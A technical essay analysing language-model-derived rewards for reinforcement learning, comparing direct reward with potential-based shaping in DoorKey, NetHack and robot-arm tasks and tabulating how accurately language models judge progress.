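The result qualifies the 12-step example, which gave +1 for each event and worked only because the agent had no choice of path. An agent that can wander needs a reward that also indicates which way is forward. Language-model comparisons should help, because if the model consistently prefers holding the key to holding nothing, an open door to holding the key, and reaching the goal to an open door, the state scores rise in the right order. However, the labels do not guarantee that the differences between scores are a suitable size. The chain of 60 states with two actions is also a very simple task.

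### The MiniGrid experiment

In a 2024 paper, Klissarov and colleagues tested the argument directly in a MiniGrid task with a key and a door, using a reward function they had trained on a language model's preference labels.

A plot of the reward model's output at every step of an episode shows that it gives reward at the key and the door. No one had specified which events to reward. A programmer could have written the same two bonuses by hand in a few minutes, but would have needed to know that keys and doors matter in this task.

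Second, Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent on this reward and compared it with a similar agent whose only reward was +1 for reaching the goal. The agent with the learned reward reached a high success rate "in a fraction of the timesteps". They call the experiment qualitative and don't give the exact fraction. They say the agent learns faster because reward at the key and the door shortens the horizon over which TD learning has to assign credit.

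The plot of the reward supports this explanation fairly well because it shows reward at the key and the door. The learning curves are weaker evidence. They show that the agent learned faster, but it would also have done so if the reward had only helped it find the goal sooner.

### Rewarding a door for what lies behind it

In the *Motif* paper, Klissarov and colleagues had already made a similar argument about NetHack, where there is often no single goal to work back from. Their list of highly preferred messages, ranked by score, began with "The door opens." and included messages about moving a boulder, going down the stairs, and finding a hidden door or passage. Few of these events are worth much in themselves, but they tend to come shortly before something that is, such as a new room with gold in it.

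Klissarov and colleagues call this kind of reward *anticipatory*, and contrast it with the usual way of encouraging exploration, which rewards an agent for reaching states it has not seen before. With the usual method, the agent gets its bonus when it sees the new room, and TD learning has to carry credit back to the act of opening the door. Motif rewards opening the door directly. Its reward therefore behaves more like a value function, since it depends on what is likely to follow as well as on what has just happened. Earlier research found that people who train agents by hand also reward actions for what they expect them to lead to.

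The clearest evidence comes from a variation in which Klissarov and colleagues changed the prompt so that the language model would prefer agents that collect gold. Most of the messages that moved furthest up the ranking were about gold pieces or counting money. But "The door resists!" and "In what direction?" also moved up, though neither mentions gold. The second appears when the player tries to open a door, as well as for some other actions. Klissarov and colleagues think the language model's preferences reflect the chance of finding gold behind the door. This is plausible, but the first message means the door has not opened, and a preference for anything to do with doors would produce the same ranking.

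An anticipatory reward also depends on an assumption about what the agent will do next. An open door is valuable to a player who will walk through it, and Klissarov and colleagues acknowledge that the argument needs "some intuitive assumption about a policy". For a new agent that wanders off after opening the door, the true value of the open door is close to zero. The language model's score is closer to the value for a competent player, and their 2024 paper finds that such scores correlate better with an agent's value function late in training than early in training. This is probably an advantage, because a score that matched the new agent's own values would give it almost no reward for opening the door, and it would be slow to discover why doors are useful.

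Klissarov and colleagues say that the language model's knowledge guides exploration and that Motif's anticipatory reward eases credit assignment. They say these two effects together may explain Motif's strong performance, but they do not estimate how much each contributes.

### Credit assignment or exploration

The same uncertainty affects the MiniGrid result, because reward at the key also makes the agent more likely to find the door and the goal by chance. Suppose only one sequence of actions solves the 12-step path, and the agent chooses at random among MiniGrid's seven actions. On average, it will get the first four steps right once in 2,401 attempts ($7^4$) and all 12 right once in about 13.8 billion ($7^{12}$). An agent that has learned the first four steps has to get only the next four right by chance. Real grids are much easier because many routes lead to the key, but reward at the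 key helps in the same way.

Rewards can even speed up learning through exploration alone. Sowerby and colleagues describe a 1993 result about Q-learning with all estimates starting at 0. If the agent gets +1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere, the time to learn good behaviour can grow exponentially with the number of states. If it instead loses 1 at every step, the time grows at most with the square of the number of states. The penalty lowers the estimates for actions the agent has already tried, so the agent tries others, even though the penalty doesn't identify which actions are useful.

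Some evidence suggests that exploration is a larger problem than credit assignment in practice. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) trained simulated robot arms on sparse reward. The runs that reached the goal by chance quickly converged to the best policy, but many others never reached it. If credit assignment had been the main obstacle, the runs that reached the goal should also have had trouble converging. However, the learning algorithm stores past experience and reuses it, so it can learn from one success many times. Credit assignment could be harder for an agent that uses each episode only once, as many do in grid worlds.

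Motif's results in NetHack support the same conclusion. Agents trained on the game's own sparse reward had a success rate of zero on the tasks of reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon. They had no goal reward to assign credit for, so Motif must have helped its agents explore on these tasks, though it may have helped in other ways too.

Neither case settles what happened in MiniGrid, where the agent trained on sparse reward seems to learn eventually. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that researchers often find it hard to separate the effects of exploration and credit assignment, and that many do so only by qualitative argument. It suggests checking whether the agent's experience contains enough successful episodes. If it does, exploration has succeeded, and any remaining failure is due to credit assignment.

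### How to separate them

Researchers usually plot success rate against the number of steps the agent has taken. The easiest check, which follows from that test, is to plot it against the number of times the agent has reached the goal. If reward at the key and the door mainly helps the agent find the goal, the curves for agents with and without it should lie close together. If it helps the agent learn from each success, the agent with the extra reward should still be ahead. The check is imperfect because the agent with the extra reward also learns from failed episodes in which it reaches the key, and the count leaves these out.

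A better experiment would separate the agent that gathers experience from the agent that learns from it. Two agents would explore DoorKey, one with reward only at the goal and the other with reward at the key, the door and the goal. The researcher would record everything they do, then train new agents on the recordings without letting them act in the grid. The researcher would also choose which rewards the new agents see.

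| | New agent sees goal reward only | New agent sees key, door and goal rewards |
|---|---|---|
| **Recordings from the explorer with goal reward only** | Baseline | Any gain comes from credit assignment |
| **Recordings from the explorer with all three rewards** | Any gain comes from exploration | Both effects together |

Both sets of recordings would need a few successful episodes, because the baseline has nothing to learn without them. The researcher could add these episodes from a scripted player. Pignatelli and colleagues took a similar precaution when they tested language models as judges, balancing their dataset so that each subgoal appeared equally often. The design's main weakness is that agents often learn badly from another agent's recordings, for reasons unrelated to either effect. This would affect all four new agents, though not necessarily equally.

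Laud and DeJong varied the delay while leaving the agent free to explore. Their agent was a simulated two-legged walker that took about 30 actions per episode, and they already had a shaping reward that worked well. The first version of the walker received this reward after every action. The second received the average over the last 5 actions after every 5, the third received the average over the last 15 after every 15, and the fourth received no shaping reward. Averaged over ten runs, the four versions first walked 11 metres after 1,400, 2,700, 4,500 and 7,000 episodes respectively. The first three used the same underlying signal, so most of the difference between them presumably comes from the delay and from the detail that averaging removes. Exploration matters less here than in DoorKey, because a walker covers some distance in almost any episode and does not have to find one particular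 square.

In DoorKey, the equivalent would be to record the rewards for the key and the door but deliver them only when the episode ends, whether or not the agent succeeds. The agent would have nearly the same incentive to fetch the key, apart from the effect of discounting, and would be rewarded in the same episodes, but it would have to learn which actions produced the reward. Its observation should include the undelivered reward recorded so far, or the delay would also hide part of the state. If credit assignment explains the MiniGrid result, an agent rewarded immediately should learn much faster than this one. If the two learn at about the same speed, and both beat the agent rewarded only at the goal, then the gain comes mostly from exploration and from the failed episodes that now contain a reward.

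Other tasks almost eliminate one of the two problems. The test collection *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) has separate groups of tasks for exploration and credit assignment. One of the credit-assignment tasks is Umbrella Length. According to *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (2023), the agent's first action in this task determines the reward at the end, up to 100 steps later, and random rewards that no action can influence arrive in between. An agent soon finds the right first action by luck, so exploration is trivial and only the delay makes the task hard. If a language model's reward sped up learning on this task, better exploration could hardly be the reason.

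## Rewarding the state or the change between states

A trained reward model scores every state, but a researcher still has to decide how to turn those scores into rewards for the agent. Under *direct reward*, the agent receives the score of its new state at every step. Under *potential-based shaping*, it receives the task's own reward plus the discounted score of the new state minus the score of the old one. The same scores may lead an agent to finish the task under one method and to avoid finishing it under the other.

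The examples below use DoorKey with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a reward of +1 at the goal. The state score is 0 without the key, 0.3 with it and 0.6 once the door is open. Reaching the goal ends the episode, and the final state has no score.

### Standing still at the open door

Suppose the agent has opened the door and stands next to the goal. If it steps onto the goal, it receives 1 and the episode is over. If it stays where it is forever, direct reward pays 0.6 at every step:

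$$0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.9^2 \times 0.6 + \dots = \frac{0.6}{1-0.9} = 6$$

The best policy is therefore never to finish. Even with a time limit, the agent does best by waiting beside the goal and stepping onto it at the last moment.

Multiplying every score by a weight below 1/6 would make standing still worth less than 1, so the agent would prefer the goal. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the weight must be below 1/60, because future steps count for more. But preference labels don't determine how large the scores are relative to the task reward, so the researcher has to find the weight by trial and error, and a very small weight gives the agent little guidance.

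An agent can also get more reward from a loop than from reaching the goal. If it keeps picking up the key and dropping it, it receives 0.3 on every other step, for a discounted total of about 1.58.

Direct reward doesn't always fail like this. Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent in their key-and-door world using the score itself as the reward, and it still learned to reach the goal. This was probably because the agent earned most of its reward at the key and the door, and little by standing still afterwards.

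### Paying for the change instead

Under potential-based shaping, picking up the key gives a reward of $0.9 \times 0.3 - 0 = 0.27$. Dropping it on the next step gives $0.9 \times 0 - 0.3 = -0.3$, or −0.27 after one step of discounting. The two cancel, however often the agent repeats them. They also cancel if the agent holds the key for a while before dropping it, because each step at an unchanged score of 0.3 gives a reward of −0.03, which offsets the extra discounting of the final −0.3.

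The cancellation works for any sequence of states. Researchers call a score that they use in this way a *potential* and write it $\Phi(s)$. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

$$[\gamma\Phi(S_1) - \Phi(S_0)] + [\gamma^2\Phi(S_2) - \gamma\Phi(S_1)] + \dots + [\gamma^T\Phi(S_T) - \gamma^{T-1}\Phi(S_{T-1})] = \gamma^T\Phi(S_T) - \Phi(S_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum *telescopes* to the first and last terms. If the final state has zero potential, only $-\Phi(S_0)$ remains. The same is true if the episode never ends and the potential is bounded, because $\gamma^T$ goes to zero. The agent can't change the state it started in, so the return of every policy shifts by the same amount.

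| Behaviour | Task reward only | With direct reward | With shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the open door: step onto the goal | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| From the open door: stand still forever | 0 | 6 | −0.6 |
| From beside the key: pick it up and hold it forever | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| From beside the key: pick it up and drop it forever | 0 | 1.58 | 0 |

Finishing beats standing still by 1 under the task reward, and it still does under shaping (0.4 against −0.6).

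Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved the general theorem. If the shaping reward has the form $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $s'$ is the state that follows $s$, then every policy that is optimal with shaping is optimal without it, and vice versa. The potential $\Phi$ can be any function of the state, even a badly wrong one. They also proved that any other added reward may change the optimal policy unless the designer knows more about the task.

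Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, notes that shaping lowers every policy's value in a state by the same $\Phi(s)$. Near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal too, which matters because agents rarely find the exact optimum. Klassen also describes a bicycle-riding agent that Randløv and Alstrøm trained in 1998, rewarding it for driving towards the goal but not punishing it for driving away. It learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. With a potential-based reward, riding back would have cancelled all the reward the agent had received for riding out.

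### Why the final state needs a potential of zero

If the last state has a nonzero potential, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(S_T)$ remains in the return, and the agent can influence it by choosing where and when the episode ends. For example, the potentials could be the earlier Bradley–Terry scores of about 0, 1.1 and 2.2 for the three stages, with the agent at the open door beside the goal and one step left. Stepping onto the goal gives $1 - 2.2 = -1.2$. If the researcher has set the potential to zero at the goal but not at states where time runs out, doing nothing gives $0.9 \times 2.2 - 2.2 = -0.22$, so the agent gets more reward by failing. If the potential is zero in both cases, doing nothing gives −2.2, and reaching the goal is again better by exactly 1.

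Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the rule covers these time-outs as well as true endings. This is easy to miss because a timed-out state looks like any other state, and the reward model will still score it.

### Adding a constant to every score

Preference labels don't determine the zero point of the scores, so the effect of adding the same amount to every score matters.

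Under direct reward, raising all scores by 1 adds 10 to the value of standing still forever, which gives the agent even less incentive to finish. Lowering them by 1 turns the three scores into −1, −0.7 and −0.4, which gives the agent an incentive to end the episode, but it may do so by failing. The earlier 12-step path then has a discounted total of about −4.8, even with the +1 at the end, so if a trap near the start ended the episode with no reward, walking into it would be the better choice. The shift is harmless only when every episode lasts the same number of steps, since all policies then gain or lose the same total.

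Under potential-based shaping, adding a constant $c$ to the potential of every non-final state changes the reward by $-(1-\gamma)c$ on ordinary steps and by $-c$ on the final step. The return over a whole episode changes by $-c$ for every policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

The constant can still determine whether the agent learns in a reasonable time. Müller and Kudenko analyse the first updates in Q-learning, when all estimates still equal their starting value $Q_{\text{init}}$. An update raises the estimate if the transition's reward exceeds $(1-\gamma)Q_{\text{init}}$ and lowers it if the reward falls short. They shift the potential so that progress raises the estimate and any other transition lowers it. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to build up speed to climb a hill, every step pays −1. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and starting estimates near 0, the matching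 shift lowers every potential by 100, which adds 1 to the reward for each ordinary step and cancels the penalty. Of the shifts they tried, the agent solved the task reliably only with this one or with no shift at all, and this one gave the best policies.

The shift causes a problem at the end of the episode, when the agent receives the 100 back whether or not it has succeeded. On a grid with a reward of −1 per step, some runs with the matching shift converged very quickly, but in others the agent kept returning to an ordinary square where time had once run out.

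The scale of the potential matters for similar reasons. For a sparse +1 reward and starting estimates of 0, Müller and Kudenko derive that the potential should lie between 0 and 1. With a potential of 2.2 at the open door, the agent receives −1.2 when it first reaches the goal, and it learns to avoid the goal until its other estimates have fallen far enough. Even a well-scaled potential can give negative rewards for small steps forward. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the shaping reward for a step from a potential of 0.6 is positive only if the next potential exceeds 0.667, so a rise from 0.6 to 0.65 gives a reward of −0.015. Müller and Kudenko reduce this problem by making the potential grow exponentially with progress.

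### When the potential is the optimal value function

The best potential would be the optimal value function $V^*$, the expected return from each state under the best policy. The expected shaped reward for action $a$ in state $s$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\,R + \gamma V^*(s')\,] - V^*(s) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking $a$ and acting optimally afterwards. The difference is 0 for an optimal action and negative for any other. An agent that simply picks the action with the highest expected shaped reward on the next step, and ignores everything later, therefore acts optimally.

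In DoorKey with $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent two steps from the goal has $V^* = 0.9$. Moving closer gives a reward of $0.9 \times 1 - 0.9 = 0$, standing still gives $0.9 \times 0.9 - 0.9 = -0.09$, and moving one step away gives $0.9 \times 0.81 - 0.9 = -0.171$. The agent can therefore learn which move is best from the immediate reward, without waiting until it reaches the goal.

An ordinary learner may still fail to use this. Müller and Kudenko gave a Q-learning agent the perfect potential on a 25-by-25 grid. With all estimates starting at 1 or at −1, it did not converge within 100,000 steps. From 1, the agent has to try every action, possibly many times, before the optimal one stands out. From −1, it settles on whichever poor action it happened to try first. Starting at 0 worked fairly well, and a value very close to 0 worked best. (The paper prints it as 0.01, but its reasoning calls for a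 value just below zero, so that an optimal action raises the estimate.)

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora) helps explain these results. It proves that an agent with shaping makes the same updates as an agent without shaping whose Q-values start at the potential. TD learning therefore has little value information left to propagate backward when the potential is accurate, but the agent still has to correct a rough potential through the same chain of updates it would need without shaping.

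### Shortening the discount horizon

A good potential makes it safe to look less far ahead, but shaping alone doesn't change the discount factor, so the agent still estimates distant rewards. *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan, 2021) uses a heuristic $h$ to shape the reward and also lowers the discount factor to $m\gamma$. Klissarov and colleagues connect this method to language-model scores. During training, $m$ rises towards 1, so the heuristic guides the agent early on and then fades out.

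Klissarov and colleagues state that a policy that solves the altered task is also optimal in the original one, though they add that the error depends on how far $h$ is from $V^*$. The original theorem, by Cheng and colleagues, is more restrictive. They split any policy's shortfall into *regret*, the loss from not having solved the altered task, and *bias*, the loss from the altered task having a different solution. They show that the bias is zero if $m = 1$ or if $h$ equals $V^*$ up to a constant. Other heuristics may give the right policy, but this isn't guaranteed.

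Because of the constant, the unknown zero point of scores trained on comparisons does no harm here. This assumes that the final state gets the same constant, since Cheng and colleagues treat a finished episode as an endless stay in a final state. They also remark that only the order in which the heuristic ranks states matters, but the theorem doesn't show this, and DoorKey gives a counterexample. Scores of 0, 1.1 and 2.2 put the stages in the right order. At $m = 0.9$ the new discount factor is 0.81, and an agent beside the goal earns $(1-m)\gamma h = 0.1 \times 0.9 \times 2.2 = 0.198$ for every step that it stands still. Standing still forever is therefore worth $0.198/0.19 \approx 1.04$, slightly more than the goal. With scores of 0, 0.3 and 0.6, which rank the stages in the same order, the agent would finish.

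Cheng and colleagues also bound the bias. If $h$, after the best constant shift, is never more than $\epsilon$ from $V^*$, the bias is at most

$$\frac{(1-m\gamma)^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\epsilon$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $m = 0.9$, the factor is about 119. The bound therefore allows the agent to lose more than the value of the goal even when every score is within 0.01 of the true value. But the bound is a worst case, and much cruder heuristics work in practice. In a ten-state chain where a small nearby reward draws a short-sighted agent away from the better route, Cheng and colleagues used the value function of a random policy as the heuristic. Its values were far too low but followed the same trend as $V^*$, and the agent found the optimal policy with $m$ at 0.5 or less. With the short-sighted policy's value function, the agent failed at $m = 0.5$ and found the optimal policy only as $m$ approached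 1.

They also compared the method with potential-based shaping on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target. The arm received −1 per step until it reached the target, and the heuristic was based on its distance from the target. Over 30 runs per method, the heuristic-guided agent reached optimal performance much faster than agents with shaping or the sparse reward alone, which both struggled to learn. Cheng and colleagues suggest that shaping did worse because it changes the scale of the rewards, to which their learning algorithm is sensitive, and because only their method lets the agent look less far ahead. If the scale was a problem, tuning the potential could have fixed it. They tuned two settings of their own method for each task but don't describe tuning the scale of the potential, so the comparison may understate how well shaping can perform.

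### Score differences without the task reward

Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, trained agents on grids with locked doors using only the change in a language model's scores. A model sees two consecutive states, described in text, and decides whether the move from one to the other was a good one. A network turns these labels into state scores, and the agent receives

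$$r_t = \Phi(S_t) - \Phi(S_{t-1})$$

Lin and colleagues describe this as a potential-based reward, but unlike the 1999 construction, it doesn't discount the new state's score, and the difference in scores replaces the task reward instead of adding to it. The theorem therefore doesn't apply, and the agent reaches the goal only if the scores lead it there.

A little algebra shows what the agent is maximising. In an episode that never ends,

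$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,[\Phi(S_{t+1}) - \Phi(S_t)] = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Phi(S_{t+1}) - \Phi(S_0)$$

The sum on the right is the return under direct reward, so an agent that discounts future reward would rank its policies the same way as under direct reward. Picking up the key and dropping it, for example, earns $0.3 - 0.27 = 0.03$ each time. The advantage appears when the episode ends, because the formula then counts the final state's score as if the agent stayed there and collected it forever. If the goal has the highest score, the agent no longer gains by stopping at the door. If the language model scores another state above the goal, no task reward corrects it.

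Rewarding the change between states also reduces the harm from uncertain labels. When the language model's labels for a pair of states are inconsistent, training pulls the two scores together, so the reward for moving between those states is close to zero. Using the score itself as the reward would still give the agent the shared score, whatever its value.

Lin and colleagues tested the idea on three grids, one with no lock, one with a single locked door and one with two locked doors, using 2,500 to 6,000 labelled pairs. They compared it with direct reward, rescaled to a mean of zero, and with a reward for reaching the goal, which shrinks with the number of steps taken. With labels from GPT-4 or the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, score differences gave the fastest learning and the highest final returns. With two weaker models, every reward built from their labels failed on both grids with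 locks.

When Lin and colleagues asked Mixtral, one of the weaker models, about each pair five times, agents trained on score differences learned faster and reached higher returns, most noticeably with one locked door. In a simulation with artificial labels that were right only 60% of the time, ten answers per pair raised the return on the hardest grid from zero to nearly optimal. Independent errors should allow this gain, since a majority of ten such answers is right about 73% of the time and the network also averages over similar states. Real labels should gain less from repeated questions, because a real model tends to repeat its mistakes.

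In nearly all these experiments, Lin and colleagues subtracted a fixed penalty at every step. They found that without such a correction, agents exploited both score differences and direct reward. The size of the penalty mattered much less for score differences, whereas many penalty sizes stopped the direct-reward agent from learning at all. A direct reward with a mean of zero rewards the agent for staying in any above-average state, so it needs the penalty to get the agent moving. In simulated robot tasks, the two methods mostly performed about equally, though direct reward did better in some runs with the weaker models.

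### Potential-based shaping from images

Müller and Kudenko (2026) keep the task reward and use the full shaping formula. Their method, VLM-PBRS, adapts the image comparisons of RL-VLM-F and uses the resulting score as a potential. The comparison with RL-VLM-F is unusually direct because both methods can use the same kind of labels and differ mainly in how they turn the score into a reward.

The agent first explores for 10,000 steps. Every 4,000 steps after that, a small vision-language model labels 20 random pairs of images from the agent's own experience, for about 5,000 labels over a million steps of training. A network learns state scores $r_\psi$ from them, and the potential is

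$$\Phi(s) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is a terminal state} \\ 0.9 \times \text{sigmoid}(r_\psi(s)) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The sigmoid maps any score to a value between 0 and 1, and the factor of 0.9 keeps the potential below the goal reward of 1, in line with the limits in the 2025 paper. Whenever the scores change, the program recalculates the shaping rewards for all stored experience. Müller and Kudenko cite an earlier proof that the optimal policy stays the same even when the potential changes during training.

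They tested the method on seven tasks with simulated robot arms. In four, from the Meta-World collection, the arm presses a button or opens a window, a drawer or a door. The other three are set in a kitchen, where it opens a microwave, turns a burner knob or flips a light switch. The task reward is 1 for every step on which the object is in its target position, and episodes always run to the step limit. The arm therefore earns more by moving the object to its target position and keeping it there, so the conflict at the open door doesn't arise, and any harm from direct reward has to come from wrong scores.

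| Task | Direct reward plus task reward | VLM-PBRS |
|---|---|---|
| Window, microwave | Better than sparse reward | Better than sparse reward, by a similar margin |
| Button, burner, light switch | Interfered with learning a good policy | Better than sparse reward |
| Drawer, door (labels no better than chance) | Fell below sparse reward | Slightly better than sparse reward |

On the button task, VLM-PBRS also learned faster than a hand-designed dense reward that used the exact positions of the arm and the button. On the kitchen tasks it was slower and less reliable. Each result is an average over only five runs. The comparison with sparse reward also isn't perfectly controlled, because the sparse-reward agents kept the last million steps of experience in memory, while the agents with language-model rewards kept 200,000.

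Müller and Kudenko then replaced the language model with a program that gave wrong labels at a chosen rate and correct ones otherwise. They ran each setting 20 times on the door task. Labels that were right at least 60% of the time sped up learning, and more accurate labels sped it up more. When fewer than half were right, agents tended to do worse at first than with sparse reward, because the shaping pushed them away from the goal. They still learned to maximise the task reward, even when every label was wrong.

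The theorem predicts this for an agent that explores enough. More surprisingly, the agents with entirely wrong labels ended up ahead of those with sparse reward. Müller and Kudenko suggest that shaping may improve exploration even when it is misleading. Wiewiora's equivalence offers a possible mechanism, because a positive potential acts like optimistic starting estimates, which encourage an agent to try actions it has not tried yet. If so, part of the gain from VLM-PBRS on the other tasks may have little to do with the accuracy of the vision-language model's labels.

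### When the subgoal changes

Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, extend shaping to an agent that follows a plan. A language model writes a list of subgoals, such as "pick up the key", and then rates from 0 to 1 how close the agent is to completing the current one. The potential $\Phi(s,g)$ depends on the state and the subgoal $g$, and the agent receives the task reward plus

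$$\gamma\,\Phi(S_{t+1}, g_t) - \Phi(S_t, g_t)$$

Hounwanou and colleagues present a proof that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged, however wrong the ratings are. The proof treats the shaping rewards as a telescoping sum, which is correct for as long as the subgoal stays the same. However, the formula uses the old subgoal $g_t$ in both terms. When the agent completes it, the next shaping reward subtracts $\Phi(S_{t+1}, g_{t+1})$, which doesn't cancel the $\Phi(S_{t+1}, g_t)$ that the agent has just received. Each switch leaves behind

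$$\gamma^{t+1}\,[\,\Phi(S_{t+1}, g_t) - \Phi(S_{t+1}, g_{t+1})\,]$$

At that moment the old subgoal is complete and should score about 1, while the new one has barely begun and should score about 0. The agent therefore keeps the leftover, which is close to a full bonus for each completed subgoal.

Such a bonus can change the optimal policy. Suppose the agent stands beside the goal, but the current subgoal is to touch a wall two steps away, and the rating is 0 until it does. Stepping onto the goal at once earns 1. Going to the wall first earns 0.9 on the second step, worth 0.81 after discounting. The agent can then go back and reach the goal on the fifth step, which adds a discounted 0.66. The detour is worth 1.47 in total, so the agent takes it. Useless subgoals are also quite likely. When Hounwanou and colleagues had a language model plan 20 MiniGrid tasks, its plans contained more than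 five unnecessary subgoals on average.

Neither of the paper's tests could have exposed the problem. The first is a calculation on a task with three states in a row, where moving forward twice earns +1, and staying earns −0.1 and returns the agent to the start. Hounwanou and colleagues compared all four policies under four potentials, one of them with values 10 to 20 times the task reward, and the best policy was the same every time. The calculation involves no change of subgoal, and it leaves a potential on the final state. With a potential of 1 everywhere, the paper reports a value of 0.71 for the best policy, which is $0.9 - 1 + 0.81$, whereas a final potential of zero would give −0.1. The best policy stayed the same because a positive final potential only makes finishing more attractive. A final potential of −2 would have made it better to move back and forth forever.

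In the other test, agents trained on a small DoorKey grid without the shaping, because rating every step would have taken weeks on the available hardware. The program that checks for completed subgoals also never detected one, so the agents spent every episode on the first item of their plan.

The proof is easy to repair by using the new subgoal for the new state, which makes the formula $\gamma\Phi(S_{t+1}, g_{t+1}) - \Phi(S_t, g_t)$. The sum then telescopes again, and the 1999 theorem applies to the combined state and subgoal. The ratings must also change, because otherwise the score would drop from nearly 1 to nearly 0 whenever the agent completed a subgoal, penalizing the agent for succeeding. Adding the number of completed subgoals to the rating would fix this. Ng and colleagues had used a potential of this kind on a grid where the agent has to collect numbered flags in order. As Klassen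 describes it, their potential estimates the number of steps remaining from the number of flags collected, so it rises with each flag and never falls.

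## How accurately language models judge progress

Potential-based shaping limits the harm from wrong scores, but how much the agent benefits still depends on how often the language model picks the better situation in a pair. Measured accuracy ranges from chance to nearly perfect, depending on the model and the pairs it compares.

### Agreement with value functions

In 2024, Klissarov and colleagues trained agents in three domains and, at several stages of training, compared each agent's value function with scores fitted to a language model's preferences. The correlation rose as the agent improved, and it was higher than the correlation between the value function and the task's own reward. The task's reward is easy to beat on this measure when it is sparse, because a reward that is zero almost everywhere correlates weakly with a value that rises throughout the episode.

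Agreement with the late value function is more useful than agreement with the early one, because a new agent's values barely distinguish one situation from another. If a new DoorKey agent reaches the goal in one episode out of 1,000 when it holds the key, and one out of 2,000 when it doesn't, its values for the two situations differ by less than 0.001. A competent agent might be 60 steps from the goal with the key and 100 steps away without it, which gives values of about 0.55 and 0.37 with $\gamma = 0.99$. A new agent's estimates also rest on very few successes, so a language model that agrees with them may only be matching noise.

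Klissarov and colleagues don't state which reward these agents learned from. If an agent trains on the language model's scores, its value function predicts those same scores, so some correlation is guaranteed. Their Wordle test avoids this problem. They wrote a near-optimal Wordle policy in code, estimated its value function from the results of its games, and found an almost perfect correlation with the language model's scores.

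Even scores that correlate very highly with true values can mislead a learner. For example, suppose the true values of ten successive states rise from 1 to 10, but a model swaps each neighbouring pair and scores them 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, 8, 7, 10, 9. The rank correlation is 0.94, yet the score falls on five of the nine steps. An agent rewarded by the change in score would receive a negative reward for those five steps, although all of them were correct.

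### Wordle with the colours changed

A language model may judge progress in Wordle well mainly because it has read a lot about the game. To test this, Klissarov and colleagues tried Eldrow, their variant with a reversed colour code. The model's preferences in Eldrow correlated very poorly with the optimal value function, but the correlation recovered when they added hints about the new rules to the prompt.

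They also measured the model's perplexity on a description of each set of rules. Perplexity is higher when a text is harder for the model to predict. Perplexity was 5.06 for the ordinary rules and 6.97 for Eldrow, and they took this fairly small gap as a sign that a better prompt might be enough.

The ordinary Wordle prompt also explains what each colour means, so the model had help with the rules in both of its successes. In an unfamiliar game, someone first has to notice that the rules differ from what the model expects. This may not be apparent from the labels, since a model that has misunderstood the rules can still answer "first" or "second" every time.

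### Consecutive states on a grid

In 2024, Lin and colleagues tested how accurately four language models compare consecutive states. They took 1,000 pairs of states from each of their three grids and checked the models' labels against the true order. They also tested the score model they had trained on each language model's labels. Each table entry gives the accuracy of the labels first, then that of the trained score model.

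| Language model | No lock | One locked door | Two locked doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0.69, 0.77 | 0.54, 0.55 | 0.58, 0.66 |
| Mixtral | 0.76, 0.89 | 0.65, 0.74 | 0.60, 0.66 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.93, 0.98 | 0.89, 0.97 | 0.90, 0.96 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.98, 0.98 | 0.99, 0.99 |

With one locked door, Llama-3 8B was barely better than guessing, which would be right about half the time. A lock probably makes the task harder because the state nearer the goal is no longer always the better one. The agent may have to walk away from the goal to reach the key, and judging by distance alone would count this as a mistake.

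The trained score model is often more accurate than the labels it learned from, because it gives each state a single number and has to fit thousands of labels at once. If the language model prefers the correct state in 65% of similar pairs, the loss is lowest when the correct state has a slightly higher score. That ranks all of those pairs correctly, including the 35% with wrong labels. A single number per state also can't reproduce a contradiction such as A above B, B above C and C above A.

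Training on many labels averages out only the errors that vary from pair to pair. If errors were independent, a majority vote over nine similar pairs would raise accuracy from 65% to about 83%. Mixtral's labels were 65% accurate with one locked door, but the scores trained on them reached only 74%, which suggests that many of its mistakes followed a pattern.

### Small vision-language models and the order of the images

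In 2026, Müller and Kudenko measured the accuracy of the labels behind VLM-PBRS, using two small open models. For each robot task, they took 100 images from successful episodes and had the models compare every image with every other in both orders, for 10,000 labels per task. A program determined the correct answers from the object's distance to its target position. If that distance was the same in both images, the program used the gripper's distance to the object.

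| Task | Model | Accuracy | Chose the second image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button | Ovis2 16B | 59.4% | 81% |
| Window | Ovis2 16B | 54.7% | 94% |
| Drawer | Ovis2 16B | 47.7% | 93% |
| Door | Ovis2 16B | 48.5% | 89% |
| Microwave | Qwen3-VL 8B | 75.3% | 40% |
| Burner | Qwen3-VL 8B | 70.2% | 41% |
| Light switch | Qwen3-VL 8B | 60.4% | 56% |

Accuracy here excludes pairs the model labelled "no preference". Always choosing the second image would give an accuracy of 49.5%, and Ovis2's labels for the drawer and the door were no more accurate than that.

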